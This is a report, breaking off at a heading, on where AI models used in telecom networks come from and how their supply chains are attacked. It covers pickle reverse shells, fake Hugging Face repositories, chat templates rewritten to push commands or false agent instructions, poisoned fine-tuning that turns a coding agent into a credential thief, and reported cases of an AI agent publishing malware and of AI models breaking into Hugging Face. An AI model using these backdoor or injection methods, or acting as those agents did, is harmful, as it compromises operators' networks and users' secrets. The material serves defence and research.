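# Model provenance and supply-chain integrity for AI in telecom networks

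## How AI models reach a telecom network and what provenance means

Mobile network operators use AI models to forecast traffic, allocate radio capacity, detect faults and advise engineers. They buy some of these models inside network equipment, install others as separate applications, and train or adapt the rest themselves, often starting from a model that another company published. The provenance of a model or dataset is the record of where it came from, who changed it and how. Integrity means only that a file is exactly what its producer released. Both matter because a model can change how the network behaves, including which cells stay on at night and which phones a cell admits.

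### The parts of a mobile network

The radio access network (RAN), made up of base stations and the equipment that controls them, links phones to the rest of the network over the air. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) describes the older arrangement, in which each manufacturer used its own hardware, software and connecting protocol for the radio unit near the antenna and the baseband unit that processes the signal. An operator that bought one unit was more or less committed to buying the other from the same company.

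In 2018 five operators (AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange) launched the O-RAN ALLIANCE to change this. Its open architecture, O-RAN, lets parts of the RAN come from different vendors and adds the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a platform for control applications. The RIC has a faster and a slower controller. The faster one runs xApps, which act on fresh measurements within about 10 milliseconds to a second, for instance to choose the cell that should take over a moving phone. The slower one runs rApps, which work on planning and policy over seconds or longer. It is part of Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), the wider system that manages the network and installs both types of application.

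*Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model is used in this system. The operator wants a radio unit with a large antenna array to use less power without hurting service. An rApp registers a trained model and uses it to work out how far the array can shrink while still meeting the service targets. The slower controller passes that limit to the faster one as a policy. An xApp then uses current measurements to pick an antenna configuration within the limit and asks the base station to apply it. The operator uses the energy and service figures to judge the savings and decide whether the model needs an update. When the model, its host and the radio node come from different suppliers, the operator also has to verify the environment the model runs in and identify which version is in use after an update or a rollback.

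The IT services company NTT DATA is installing an AI agent in the radio network of a large operator in Japan. When an outage ends, many phones try to reconnect at once. According to NVIDIA's account of the project, the agent monitors demand across the network and decides when and how particular cells should admit new users.

The core network sits behind the RAN. It checks subscribers' identities, sets up their data sessions and carries their traffic onward. AI in the core runs mainly in the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which the mobile standards body 3GPP defines. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) divides the NWDAF into a part that trains models and a part that applies them to produce analytics. The NWDAF can predict a surge in signalling, the control messages that phones and the network exchange, so that other functions can prepare for it. It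 can also reduce the trial and error in setting quality parameters for a data session. The core's policy function used to set the parameters, check whether the service met its requirements and adjust them, sometimes repeating the process several times. With the NWDAF's predictions, it can start from values that are likely to work.

The NWDAF's training and analytics parts can run in separate instances, and the function that calculates a phone's location can also fetch a model from the NWDAF, subject to 3GPP's authorisation rules. Models can therefore move between network functions even within a single operator's core.

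Management is the work of configuring all this equipment, watching for faults and repairing them, and it is where language models are most visible. Cassava Technologies is building a platform for Africa's multi-vendor networks with three agents. One monitors the network and recommends changes, another applies them, and the third assesses the effect and can reverse them. AT&T has put a telecom language model called OTel 2.0 into production, as de Looper (2026) reported in August in *AT&T runs OTel 2.0 on AMD and Dell hardware*. In early 2026 the GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile operators, reported that only 16 per cent of telecom generative AI deployments served network operations.

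### Supply routes

The oldest route, and the one an operator notices least, is through equipment vendors' software. Vendors have long included self-optimising functions in base-station software. The operator sets performance targets, and an algorithm it cannot inspect adjusts the radio to meet them. If the vendor replaces that algorithm with a trained model, the model arrives in an ordinary software release. The operator then depends on the vendor to disclose that the software contains a model and to provide all information about its origin.

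A RIC application lets the operator choose the algorithm and install or update it without changing the base-station software. Chih-Lin I and colleagues see this as the purpose of opening the RAN to third parties. It also means more suppliers, since different companies may make the application, the controller that hosts it and the radio it steers.

Operators can also train models themselves. In principle this gives the best provenance record, because the operator holds the data and observed the training. In practice, suitable data is hard to get. Taksande and colleagues point out that telecom companies are reluctant to share network logs, which leaves an operator with few subscribers without enough training data. They add that traffic patterns change over time and differ between regions, so accuracy often requires separate models for different places. Even a large operator rarely trains a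 model from scratch. NVIDIA's *Telecom Leaders Call Up Agentic AI to Improve Network Operations* describes how SoftBank built its network configuration model by training an existing large language model on its own network data.

The remaining route is adaptation, in which a supplier or operator builds on a pretrained model, meaning one that someone else trained. The pretrained model is called the parent of the new one. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, turns the parent into a telecom model at a fraction of the original cost. Many parents are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour) but usually not the data used to train them. The routes overlap a good deal because rApp suppliers and equipment vendors can also adapt downloaded models.

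### Open Telco AI

The clearest public example of the adaptation route is Open Telco AI, which the GSMA launched in Barcelona on 2 March 2026. The GSMA argued that general-purpose models handle telecom work badly, misreading network data and standards documents. It therefore created a shared portal for open-weight telecom models, training data, computing capacity and a leaderboard of seven telecom benchmarks. AT&T supplied models, and the chip company AMD supplied computing capacity.

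Johan Ottosson, a strategy executive at the network company Arelion, told RCR Wireless News (2026) that earlier federations in the industry had fallen apart. In November the GSMA signed a letter of intent on open telecom AI with the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The letter is non-binding and, according to *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026), has no funding or timeline yet. Whatever happens to the consortium, people are already downloading the models, whose histories are unusually easy to trace.

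The company AdaptKey AI, for example, built a telecom model on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which NVIDIA trained from scratch between September and December 2025. AdaptKey fine-tuned the base model for 84 hours on four GPUs, using about 1.3 million telecom examples, including questions on standards, network traces and configuration files. The GSMA then listed the result in its public catalogue, next to the dataset that AdaptKey had used. NVIDIA promises operators "full transparency into how it was trained and what data was used". For the fine-tuning step at least, this puts operators in a stronger position than most model buyers.

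AT&T contributed the OTel family of models. The first generation has 18 language models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (individual weights), and by late June 2026 people had downloaded OTel models more than 18 million times. OTel 2.0 is larger than most of its predecessors. According to Powell's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, an account from the GSMA's side, AT&T started from Gemma 4 31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and trained it further on text derived from the documents of seven standards and industry bodies. Powell adds that others can download the OTel models and fine-tune them again. An operator that does so adds another link to the chain, as does any supplier that sells the result.

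### Four separate questions

Deciding whether a model is trustworthy enough to install involves four questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

It can be hard to tell who made a model from the page where it is published. AT&T's first OTel models are on the repository site Hugging Face under the personal account of Farbod Tavakkoli, an AT&T contributor, rather than a company account. The complete description of AdaptKey's model, including its citation, also appears on Hugging Face's *nemotron testing* page, which belongs to an unrelated account and has an address that mentions neither AdaptKey nor telecoms. Nothing suggests wrongdoing, and people often copy models for testing. But anyone can paste a description above any file, so the description cannot establish who produced the weights. The organization hosting a model may not be its developer either. NVIDIA (2026)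 offers Gemma 4 31B-IT on its own site and states that it neither owns nor developed the model.

Asking the model to identify itself is no better. AT&T trained OTel 2.0 to say that AT&T's Chief Data Office made it, and the model's documentation, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, recommends asking as a check after installation. This is a sensible way to catch an engineer who has loaded plain Gemma by mistake, but it can't detect a deliberate substitute, because an impostor could train another model to give the same answer.

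A model's family name does not identify its training data or parent model. In Hugging Face's *OTel LLM 4B IT* entry, the parent is a Gemma model from Google, while the 24-billion-parameter model in Hugging Face's *OTel LLM 24B IT* entry descends from a model by Liquid AI. An operator that had approved "OTel" would have approved models with at least two different ancestries.

A model's provenance includes more than its parent model. The OTel 2.0 team turned about 15 billion tokens of raw documents (a token is a word or a piece of one) into roughly 440 billion training tokens, about 29 times as many, and other models did much of that work. GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0* lists Microsoft's Phi-4 for data preparation and synthetic text, and a model called OSS-120B for heavier reasoning. Microsoft's *First-of-its-kind telecom AI deployment* gives a figure of more than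 700 billion tokens a month for Phi-4. An error or bias in Phi-4 could therefore have reached OTel 2.0 through its training text, even though OTel 2.0 inherited no weights from Phi-4. Outsiders would struggle to check this. For the first generation, AT&T and its partners released the question-and-answer examples they had derived from the source documents, but not the documents, and Google has not published Gemma's training data.

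Producers often change their models after release. A copy of the *OTel 2.0 LLM 31B IT* page on another user's Hugging Face account preserves an early notice in which the developers expected to replace the weights within hours and weekly after that. They advised users to pin a specific revision or checkpoint hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. FriendliAI's documentation uses the same model name but describes a different training method and a version that accepts images, which the earlier notice had ruled out. Two operators could therefore both truthfully report that they run OTel-2.0-LLM-31B-IT and have different models.

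Someone other than the producer can also change a model, and attackers have uploaded malicious models to public repositories. AdaptKey's sample code for loading its model turns on an option that lets the repository's Python code run on the user's machine, so the integrity of that code, as well as the weights, matters to an operator that follows the instructions.

A model from a known maker, with a documented parent and an intact file, can still give bad advice. AdaptKey reports a combined score of 596 for its model on eight telecom tests, against 538 for the Nemotron parent. The comparison is fair because AdaptKey tested both models the same way, but the method inflates both scores. When an answer scored below a threshold, AdaptKey prompted the model again, up to five times, and kept the best result, whereas a network engineer usually gets the first answer.

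OTel 2.0's developers say more directly that they have not validated the model against the step-by-step procedures that engineers follow on live equipment, and that its training data left out vendor command references and live network measurements. They also describe a fault unrelated to provenance, in which a default software setting on one generation of AMD chips can make the model return garbled text while the server reports success. The weights are the same whether or not the fault occurs, so an operator could verify every byte of them and still get garbled text. A useful record of a model therefore also covers the software and settings used to run it.

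### Why reading the weights does not settle them

An engineer can read source code, where a line that opens a network connection or switches off a transmitter is in a specific place and usually has a name. A reviewer can ask why the line is there and compare two versions to see which instructions changed. The program that runs may differ from the code the reviewer saw, but a reviewer can generally understand a single line on its own.

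OTel 2.0 is a 62.6-gigabyte collection of about 31 billion numbers, called weights, in 1,188 tables, or tensors. No single weight corresponds to a rule such as "never switch off the last carrier on a site". The model computes each answer by passing the input through many layers of multiplications, and any rule it follows is spread across those layers.

Comparing a model's weights with its parent's can show which parts training changed. The OTel 2.0 developers compared their model with Gemma tensor by tensor. The 356 tensors that handle images were bit-for-bit identical to Gemma's. Training had changed the 832 language tensors, shifting individual values by up to 0.049. Anyone with both files can repeat the comparison and confirm that the image part is unmodified Gemma. However, the comparison cannot show whether a shift of 0.049 taught the model a clause of a 3GPP specification or planted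 a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

AdaptKey's method should leave a neater trace. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a correction to it from two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*. The finished matrix is

*W′* = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

where *r* is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be, and α is a scaling factor. AdaptKey set *r* = 64 and α = 128, so each matrix it adapted became *W* + 2*BA*. It then merged the sum into one ordinary set of weights. Someone who holds the Nemotron parent can subtract *W* from *W′* and should find, apart from rounding, a difference of rank 64 or less. An unrelated model would almost never produce that pattern. So the subtraction is good evidence about the parent, and it gives no account of the 1.3 million examples that shaped *B*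 and *A*.

Nobody can reverse training to recover a model's training data, because training compresses a very large dataset into a fixed quantity of numbers, and different datasets can produce models that behave almost alike. Information about the data has to come from whoever held the data, in a record they made at the time.

### An invented example: a load-forecasting rApp

The following product is hypothetical, but each of its features has a counterpart in the cases above. A software company sells an operator an rApp that forecasts the load on every cell and recommends which carriers to switch off at night. A carrier is a block of radio spectrum on which a cell transmits. A site may have several, and each draws power even when few phones are using it.

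The supplier built the forecasting model by downloading a time-series model, which an outside publisher had pretrained to continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuning it on traffic data from another operator. The product arrives in three pieces: a container with the program and the software libraries it needs, a weights file that holds the model, and a configuration file with settings such as the forecast load below which a carrier may be switched off. The supplier sends an update every month.

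The operator buying the model has a contract only with the supplier, but the model also depends on at least two other parties: the publisher of the underlying time-series model and the operator whose traffic data was used for fine-tuning. That other operator may well have forbidden the supplier to show its data to a competitor. If it serves commuter suburbs and the buyer serves a holiday coast, the forecasts could be wrong every August even if nobody tampered with the model.

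Someone can also tamper with an rApp without changing its model. Suppose the configuration allows a carrier to be switched off when its forecast load is under 10 per cent, and someone changes the figure to 60. The weights file still matches its fingerprint and the forecasts are as accurate as before, but the rApp starts recommending that the operator switch off busy carriers.

The monthly updates make record-keeping harder. The operator's tests of the April release are evidence only about that release. If the operator rolls back to the May release in June after network problems, it has to know which container, weights and configuration made up that release, and whether all three were restored.

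## Incidents and measurements from the supply of models

Between 2024 and late 2026, security researchers reported attacks through every kind of file supplied with a model: program code, weights and configuration. Most targeted people who downloaded models or software packages from public repositories.

### How loading a model can run code

For years, the usual way to save a trained model in Python, the language most AI developers use, was pickle, a built-in format. The machine-learning library PyTorch adopted it for its model files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and one of these instructions calls a function with given arguments. Legitimate files use it to rebuild complicated objects such as tensors. An attacker can use it to call a different function, such as the one that passes a command to the operating system. Python then runs the command while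 loading the file, before the model makes any predictions.

Hugging Face released a weights-only format called safetensors in 2022 to remove this risk. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes its layout. A file begins with the size of its header, then the header, which lists each tensor's name and data type. The rest is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has no call to redirect. It also cannot hold the model's architecture, which has to come from other files.

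Safetensors protects the computer that loads a model, but it does not protect a network that relies on the model's output. A forecasting model trained to underestimate the load on certain cells, perhaps only when a trigger is present, could be saved as a valid safetensors file and would load without warning.

### Malicious models on public repositories

The software company JFrog scans new Hugging Face uploads several times a day. Its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in February 2024, counted about 100 models with executable payloads. The company looked most closely at a PyTorch file from a new user called baller423. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can send commands. The attacker's address belonged to a South Korean research network. JFrog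 connected a decoy machine full of fake credentials to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command before the connection closed a day later.

The figure of 100 overstates the number of criminals. JFrog excluded false alarms, but concluded that most of the payloads came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters trying to show that they could run code, in one case by opening the calculator on a Mac. The report is better evidence that such code could reach users through models on Hugging Face, which scanned pickle files and labelled suspicious ones as unsafe but still let people download them.

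A year later the security company ReversingLabs found two more pickle models that opened reverse shells. The malicious code could run even though the files were damaged. According to *nullifAI*, a case record from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours. Developers then improved Picklescan, which searches pickle files for dangerous instructions, to handle damaged ones.

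The attacks reported in 2026 were more plainly criminal. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified malicious code in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The fake repository's description instructed users to run a script. One function in the script was named as if it verified a checksum, but it switched off a security check on web connections and fetched commands from a public website. On Windows, the commands installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

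HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names matching one of two automatic patterns. The attackers probably manufactured the repository's popularity, so it was not a reliable sign of quality. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

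A larger campaign began in September. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of open-weight language models, and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The attack depended on `trust_remote_code`, the same kind of option that AdaptKey's sample code turns on. The repository's Python code ran before any weights loaded.

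The most popular repository in the campaign contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process, and some versions also opened a reverse shell. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, although the researchers caution that this is not a count of infected servers. Pluto Security estimated the attacker's earnings at about $5,000. The scanners on Hugging Face, supplied by Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect the Python code's malicious behaviour. Researchers found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope deleted the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

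Requiring safetensors weights would not have protected an operator, because the attack never used a weights file. Switching off `trust_remote_code` should block this kind of attack, but in 2026 researchers found ways around that setting. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, that let a payload in a model's configuration file run during an ordinary load even with the option off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* covers similar flaws in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library. In one, the library checked a repository's configuration and then requested the files again about 0.3 seconds later, so an attacker who changed the configuration in between could get unchecked code to run. Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws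 in May.

According to the same article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July through the code that processes datasets. The article does not report that they altered any hosted model. Even so, the intrusion gives operators a reason to keep their own record of each file's hash, because the hashes a repository publishes can't be trusted if an intruder controls it.

In November 2026, Düzgün found malware in model files on Hugging Face that otherwise worked. The scan, reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a popular format for running language models locally. In two of them, the attacker had appended a Windows remote-access program after the last tensor, where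 the software that runs the model never reads. Days later, the attacker rewrote the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it. The new template instructed the model to begin its answers with a command that would unpack the hidden program if the user ran it.

Safetensors blocks half of this attack because its loader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end. But models in that format also come with a chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can change in the same way. When a trigger phrase appeared, another attacker's template inserted a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. That would matter most to an operator whose agents can apply changes to the network.

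Making such fakes is getting easier. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole credentials. The payload ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's API key and database password. JFrog discovered the case on 24 November, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

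### Abandoned names

Checking hashes would not have exposed most of these fakes, because the victims had chosen the wrong publisher and received exactly the files the attackers had published. A user can also request a model from the right publisher and still receive an attacker's file.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explained how an attacker could replace a model on Hugging Face by registering its author's deleted account name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's own name. When an author deleted an account, the name became available again. Whoever registered it could upload a new model under the old model's name, and any program that still requested the old model would receive the replacement. If the author had moved the model to another account before deleting the original, Hugging Face would redirect requests to the new location,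 and users would notice nothing. Once somebody claimed the old name, those requests would go to the attacker's model instead.

Saraf and Balassiano, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used abandoned Hugging Face account names to attack two commercial cloud services. Google's Vertex AI still listed some models as verified after their authors' accounts had disappeared from Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of the missing account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

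The researchers did this as a demonstration, not a criminal attack, and removed their payloads afterwards. They had told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them.

The remedy is to request a fixed revision of a model, or to keep a checked copy in storage that the operator controls. The OTel 2.0 developers gave similar advice about pinning, though for a different reason. Pinning also matters for products with regular updates. If the supplier of the load-forecasting rApp downloaded its parent model by name alone for each monthly build, the parent could change between builds without the supplier deciding to change it.

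### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs one interface to many companies' language models. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports roughly three million downloads of the package a day. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions under the package's real name.

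The attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build process used Trivy without fixing which version to run. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives their understanding of how the attack worked. All the build steps ran in a shared environment that held permanent credentials for publishing releases. A compromised copy of Trivy ran there and could read the credentials, so the attackers could publish as LiteLLM.

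At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and version 1.82.8 soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. InfoQ counted more than 40,000 downloads of the compromised versions.

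OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports a much larger figure, 434,000 affected software pipelines. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so the download count is more reliable, although one download can end up in many systems.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected, because the image fixed the version of every package it depended on. Other users could not have found the malicious code by reading the project's public source, because the attackers had bypassed the code repository and uploaded directly to PyPI. To check its earlier releases, LiteLLM compared each published package with the source code it was supposed to come from. It has also begun signing its Docker images.

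Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, discovered the attack. It was easy to discover because a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the host machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Trend Micro thinks better-written malware would have gone unnoticed.

Seven weeks later, another campaign used the same kind of route. LiteLLM's second *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 11 May researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 packages on the JavaScript index npm and two on PyPI, including the official Python package of the AI company Mistral.

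### Counting unsafe files

Incident reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. Surveys of public repositories can show how many people remain exposed, but researchers have counted different things.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 4,023 Hugging Face repositories containing 22,834 model files. Of these files, 9,368 used safetensors and 13,466, or 59 per cent, used formats that the study classes as unsafe. The unsafe class includes ONNX, a format for exchanging models between different software. Unlike pickle, ONNX describes a model's calculations and does not carry Python objects, so the 59 per cent is not the share of files that can run code on loading.

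*PickleBall* (2025) tracked model formats in popular repositories (at least 1,000 downloads a month) up to March 2025. Pickle was still common, and monthly downloads of pickle models were rising. Repositories that offered only safetensors or GGUF files had few downloads by comparison. However, a repository can offer the same model in several formats, so a download from one that includes a pickle file does not prove that the user loaded the pickle.

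*DITTO* (2026) reports the newest count, which covers recently created, popular repositories. It started with 10,125 models whose file extensions suggested pickle. Hugging Face had valid scan results for 8,859 of them and had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 (about a third) "caution" and 21 (roughly one in 400) unsafe. Publishers were still choosing pickle four years after safetensors appeared, but these figures do not give its share of all new models, because the study selected files that were likely to be pickle.

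The label counts also depend on the scanner's accuracy. An automatic scan can miss a new technique, as happened with the fake Qwen2 models, and it can label a harmless file "caution". Düzgün's count of five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories has a similar limitation. The search looked for hidden bytes and altered templates in GGUF files online on a single day, so it excluded attacks by other methods and repositories Hugging Face had already deleted.

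None of these counts measures how many publishers document their training data or sign their files. On the buyers' side, TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports a survey by TM Forum, an industry association, and IBM's Institute for Business Value. It found that 72 per cent of communications providers believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, but only 14 per cent could produce evidence for that belief. The question covered more than provenance, so even fewer may have been able to document where every model came from.

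### Compromises through telecom suppliers

Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the telecom supplier Telnyx was affected in the same way. Its customers use its voice and messaging services from their own software, often through a Python package that Telnyx publishes. Telnyx (2026) reported that two unauthorised versions of the package appeared on PyPI on 27 March, the first at 03:51 UTC. PyPI had quarantined both by 10:13, so the first was available for up to six hours and 22 minutes, many times longer than the LiteLLM versions were.

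SecurityWeek's *Telnyx Targeted in Growing TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack* traces the campaign to the compromise of Trivy on 19 March. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the LiteLLM and Telnyx incidents. When Telnyx issued its notice, it was still investigating how the attackers had obtained its publishing credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the malicious releases of both packages to an access token exposed through Trivy.

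Telnyx says its network, voice and messaging services and AI systems were unaffected, because the package is only a client for its public interfaces and has no privileged access. But its customers were at risk, and anyone who had installed a malicious version had to replace every password and key the affected machine could reach. An operator could suffer the same harm from a package on an engineer's laptop, even if the supplier's network was secure.

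The Telnyx case is indirectly relevant to RAN applications. No AI model was altered, and Telnyx does not supply radio equipment, but an xApp or rApp is also a container of software packages, and its supplier may rely on automated builds like LiteLLM's.

AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, has warned that third-party software providers and AI agents could create security risks that extend beyond any single telecom network. According to its security officer, Terje Jensen, Telenor is asking suppliers whether they use advanced AI models to look for vulnerabilities in their products and what they have found. It wants to hear about weaknesses before a patch is ready so that it can take other precautions in the meantime.

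### Rare, or hard to notice?

Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, thinks developers' everyday tools and open-source packages deserve most of the attention. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, he says that most active incidents hit these targets, while manipulated model weights remain mainly a subject for research and conference demonstrations. The incidents of 2026 largely fit that description. The LiteLLM and Telnyx incidents were package compromises, and even the fake models on Hugging Face mostly delivered conventional malware through scripts.

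Attackers have a good economic reason to steal credentials and cryptocurrency, which are useful to almost any criminal and can be collected from thousands of victims at once. Altering the weights of a traffic-forecasting model requires knowledge of one operator's network and brings no obvious payment. However, an attacker who wanted to disrupt a particular country's communications would weigh this differently and would have good reason to avoid attention.

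Lee adds that it would be dangerous to assume the newer threats will stay theoretical. The GGUF attacks partly support this warning. Researchers showed in July 2025 that someone could hide instructions in a chat template, and by November 2026 attackers were using the method on Hugging Face. But those attackers changed the template and the unused end of the file, which is much easier than planting a chosen behaviour in the weights.

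The other reply to the practitioners' view is that altered models are harder to detect than malware. Malware eventually has to act on a computer, such as by contacting a server or using a processor, and defenders have decades of experience looking for that activity. Even so, they found the LiteLLM attack partly through a bug in the attackers' code and the Qwen2 campaign through files left behind by mistake. An altered model may only give slightly worse answers. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore much weaker evidence of absence for tampered weights than for malicious packages.

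In a mobile network, the symptoms of a tampered model would also have innocent explanations. If a load forecaster began to underestimate evening traffic at a few sites, engineers would see congestion and might blame a new housing estate, a football match or a model that needed retraining. To find out whether anyone had changed the model, they would need to know which weights had been running that evening and compare them with a trusted copy.

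## Experiments and theory on planting and finding hidden behaviour

Most knowledge of backdoors comes from researchers who plant them in their own models, because criminals have so far preferred to use stolen passwords rather than alter weights. A typical experiment changes a clean model's training data or weights, then tests the result on inputs with and without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs. A buyer who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which a competent attacker leaves almost unchanged.

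### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

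The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, with the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each token is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

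Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without the poison.

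This makes poisoning hard to catch by reviewing a sample of the training data. Suppose an attacker hid 250 examples in a dataset of 1.3 million, the size AdaptKey used for its telecom model. A reviewer who read 1,000 examples at random would have about a one in six chance of seeing any of them. The reviewer would need to read about 15,600 to have a 95 per cent chance, and would still have to recognise a poisoned example on sight.

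The figure of 250 may not carry over to other backdoors, since gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean data. The last party to train a model is therefore in a better position to leave a working backdoor than someone who plants documents on the web.

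ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, describes an attack from that position. The security company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba that can call external tools, on 625 examples. In 125 of them, it added a trigger phrase to the user's message and replaced the correct reply with an instruction to download and run a script. It then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, Codex ran the script, which sent the project's stored credentials to a server the researchers controlled.

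The trigger worked in all 50 tests, and the model chose the right tool in all 50 tests without it. Fifty tests without the trigger are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy, since a model that failed 5 per cent of the time could still pass them all. But the company got similar results on a smaller model, using 15 poisoned examples in 1,500. The trigger worked 75 to 98 per cent of the time across three runs, and accuracy without it stayed at 99 per cent or above. The whole project cost less than $50.

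The backdoored model had learned to request a particular web address, which safetensors does not prevent. Whoever controls the address can change the script long after a customer has installed the model. In a telecom network, the risk is greatest where a language model can apply configuration changes, as one of Cassava's agents does. This kind of backdoor could do much less harm in an agent that may run only a fixed list of network commands and has no general access to a command line.

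Such a trigger can give itself away if it goes off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often this happens in three backdoored tool-using models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on more than 94 per cent of triggered queries in every configuration. One-word triggers also activated the backdoor on roughly 1 per cent of 5,000 ordinary queries, and triggers of two or more words on 0.3 per cent or less. Scores on a general chat benchmark fell by under 1 per cent. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, the 5,000 ordinary queries would produce about 15 strange tool calls. A tester could catch these by reading the log of tool calls, but probably not by grading only the final answers.

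Choosing a different model family offers little protection. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, trained five open-weight models with different architectures to insert malicious code into particular software projects, and reports that the method worked reliably on all of them. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, concludes more generally: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

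### Changing a small part of the weights

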